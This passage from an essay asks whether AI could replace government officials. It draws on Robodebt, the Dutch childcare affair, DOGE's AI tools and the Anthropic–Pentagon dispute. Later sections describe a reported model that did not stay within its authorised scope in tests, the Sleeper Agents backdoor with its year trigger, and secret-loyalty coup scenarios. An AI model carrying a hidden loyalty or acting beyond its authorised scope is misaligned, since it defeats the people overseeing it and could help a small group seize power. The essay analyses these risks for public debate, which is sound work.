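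Several people had the chance to stop the scheme. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers warned that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against several of the debts. The government did not appeal, so no higher court had to rule on the whole scheme, and it continued in other cases. The government did not concede that an average could not prove a debt until 2019, when one recipient took her case to the Federal Court.

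A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and strongly criticised ministers and senior officials. A separate inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left. Taxpayers paid for the refunds and compensation.

People made more of the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Childcare benefit helps working parents pay for nurseries and is separate from the child benefit mentioned above. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and staff investigated those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, and that staff could not see why the model had selected a case.

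The tax authority also interpreted the law harshly. A parent who could not account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, so failing to account for €500 could lead to a debt of €10,000. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but they had chosen the harsh interpretation of the law themselves, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister. Prosecutors decided not to charge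 the tax authority.

Officials in both countries could see that something was wrong, yet the schemes continued for years. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on human officials to resist unlawful orders. But Palmen's memo and the Australian legal advice later helped investigators establish what the governments had known. Developers could train an AI system to give the same warnings, perhaps more consistently than people do. Governments would then have to make sure someone outside the agency could read them.

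### What a ruler cannot order in advance

In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reply to Ball and to Bullock and colleagues. They object that these predictions treat administration as carrying out an existing plan, when officials constantly have to weigh goals that have no common measure. During the Great Depression, the American agency that created public jobs could choose projects that would do most to revive the economy or ones that would help the unemployed immediately. No formula could determine how much of one goal to give up for the other.

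This is a good reason to doubt that AI could find the best policy, but it does not rule out replacing the officials with AI. They had no formula either, and a ruler might think an AI system's choices were good enough. But where the ruler had given no instructions, those choices would depend on how the developer had trained the system, so he might face less resistance from below without having much more control.

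Farrell and Shalizi also expect subordinates to manipulate the system's inputs. If the Chinese government used AI to write reports on the local officials who have exaggerated economic growth, those officials could tell their staff to fill the files with flattering documents. Replacing the local officials with AI could prevent this, but companies and citizens would still supply much of the information and would have their own reasons to mislead.

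An AI system can also make a government's official beliefs harder to question. It could explain how a national strategy applies to ball-bearing factories, even if no leader had considered the subject, and it might hide facts that contradicted the official view. In China under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took grain that people needed to survive, and more than 30 million starved. A model trained to avoid politically awkward subjects, as some Chinese models are, could make such a mistake more likely.

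Dictators face a further problem, which Farrell and Shalizi take from Yang (2026). Software can predict unrest only if it has examples to learn from, but people who fear punishment hide their opinions. The more thoroughly a government suppresses protest, the less data it has about who would protest if they could. A model trained on past protests may therefore miss a new kind of opposition.

Yang's argument applies more to predicting dissent than to repressing it. A government that cannot tell who secretly opposes it can still use cameras to identify people once they gather, and arrest the organisers that evening. If police could respond quickly enough, they would have less need to know in advance who opposes the government.

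Farrell and Shalizi tentatively predict that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. This seems right for work such as running a health service, which requires accurate information and many good decisions, but a leader who only wants to silence opponents needs much less of both.

### AI in the DOGE programme

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up in January 2025 and Elon Musk led in practice for its first months, came closest to a real attempt to replace officials with AI. The Knight Institute essay describes one of its authors asking a person close to DOGE whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of these jobs anyway.

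The documented uses of AI were much more modest. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described a tool that a DOGE engineer had built to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and labelled over 2,000 "munchable". It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any.

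*Wired* reported in April 2025 that DOGE had put a college student in charge of using AI to rewrite housing regulations. According to court records that the *New York Times* described in March 2026, DOGE staff also asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants had anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to answer in under 120 characters and used the answers to help decide which grants to cancel.

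In these cases AI helped people choose what to cut, quickly and often badly, but people still gave the orders and carried them out. DOGE overcame resistance by older methods than AI. When David Lebryk, a senior Treasury official, resisted giving DOGE staff access to the federal government's payment system, his superiors put him on leave, and he retired.

Trump's administration did not need AI to remove Lebryk, but if a government dismisses too many of the people who know how its payments work, the payments stop. AI that could do their jobs would remove this limit. It would also reduce the influence of officials who kept their posts, because their threats to resign would matter less. DOGE's tools were far from able to do these jobs, but they were built with early models, and 2026 models can do much more.

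### Whom would an AI official obey?

Walters had several obligations. He worked for the president, he ran an agency with its own traditions, and the law told him how to treat taxpayers. An AI system in his place would also depend on the company that trained it. When these obligations conflict, someone has to decide which comes first:

| If the system put this first | What would happen to Nixon's list | Who would gain control |
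|---|---|---|
| The head of government | The audits would begin | The president |
| The law | It would refuse, if it understood the law correctly | Legislators, courts and whoever taught it to interpret the law |
| The agency | The head of the tax service would decide | Senior officials |
| The developer | The company's rules on permitted uses would decide | The company |

The law is often unclear, which makes it hard for an AI official to put the law first, even if that sounds like the best rule. An official that refused every order of doubtful legality would halt much of a government's work. One that trusted its department's interpretation of the law would have sent the Robodebt letters. As a compromise, an AI official could refuse only plainly unlawful orders and report doubtful ones to a court or an independent inspector.

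Developers and governments have already disagreed over who decides how AI may be used. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order.

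Anthropic's refusal resembles Walters's, but a company is not accountable to the public in the way a tax commissioner is. An elected government has good reason to object if a supplier can veto its policies, but less reason to object to limits that the legislature has set. If Congress wrote restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, they would apply to every supplier, and a president could not avoid them by switching suppliers.

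Nobody can yet assume that an AI official would reliably obey any of these parties. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A ruler who replaced disobedient officials with such a system would still face disobedience, and might find it harder to understand than that of Walters, who could explain why he had put the list in a safe.

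### Seizing power with fewer people

If AI became reliably obedient, the greatest danger might come from the people it obeyed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others.

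Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along with it is only about 13%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to 82%. Real people influence one another, so one refusal can lead to many more, and an early success can lead more people to obey.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that stayed hidden while governments and armies adopted the models. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

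Researchers have already produced simple versions of the hidden behaviour that secret loyalty would involve. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyalty that guided a model's behaviour in complicated situations for years would be much harder to create, and auditors would have more chances to notice it.

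The argument depends heavily on how much work still requires people. A coup leader with excellent AI but few robots would still need human soldiers to hold buildings and streets. Sole access to the best models may also last only months if competitors stay close behind. The danger would be greatest after armies had automated much of their force, or if one developer used AI to improve its own models so quickly that nobody else could keep up.

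Soldiers can each decide whether to obey an order, whereas copies of one AI model are likely to all make the same decision. If the developer had trained the model well, every copy might refuse an unlawful order, even those commanded by officers who would have obeyed it. But if someone had trained the model to obey, no copy would refuse as the Alpha unit did.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, even when the developer's own executives order it. They also want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and governments to share access to powerful systems among several institutions. Armies should buy AI from more than one developer, so that no single company's training determines how all their systems behave. These measures would restore some of the independence that an army loses when it replaces many soldiers with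 copies of one model. But they would do little if a president could replace any supplier whose system refused his orders.
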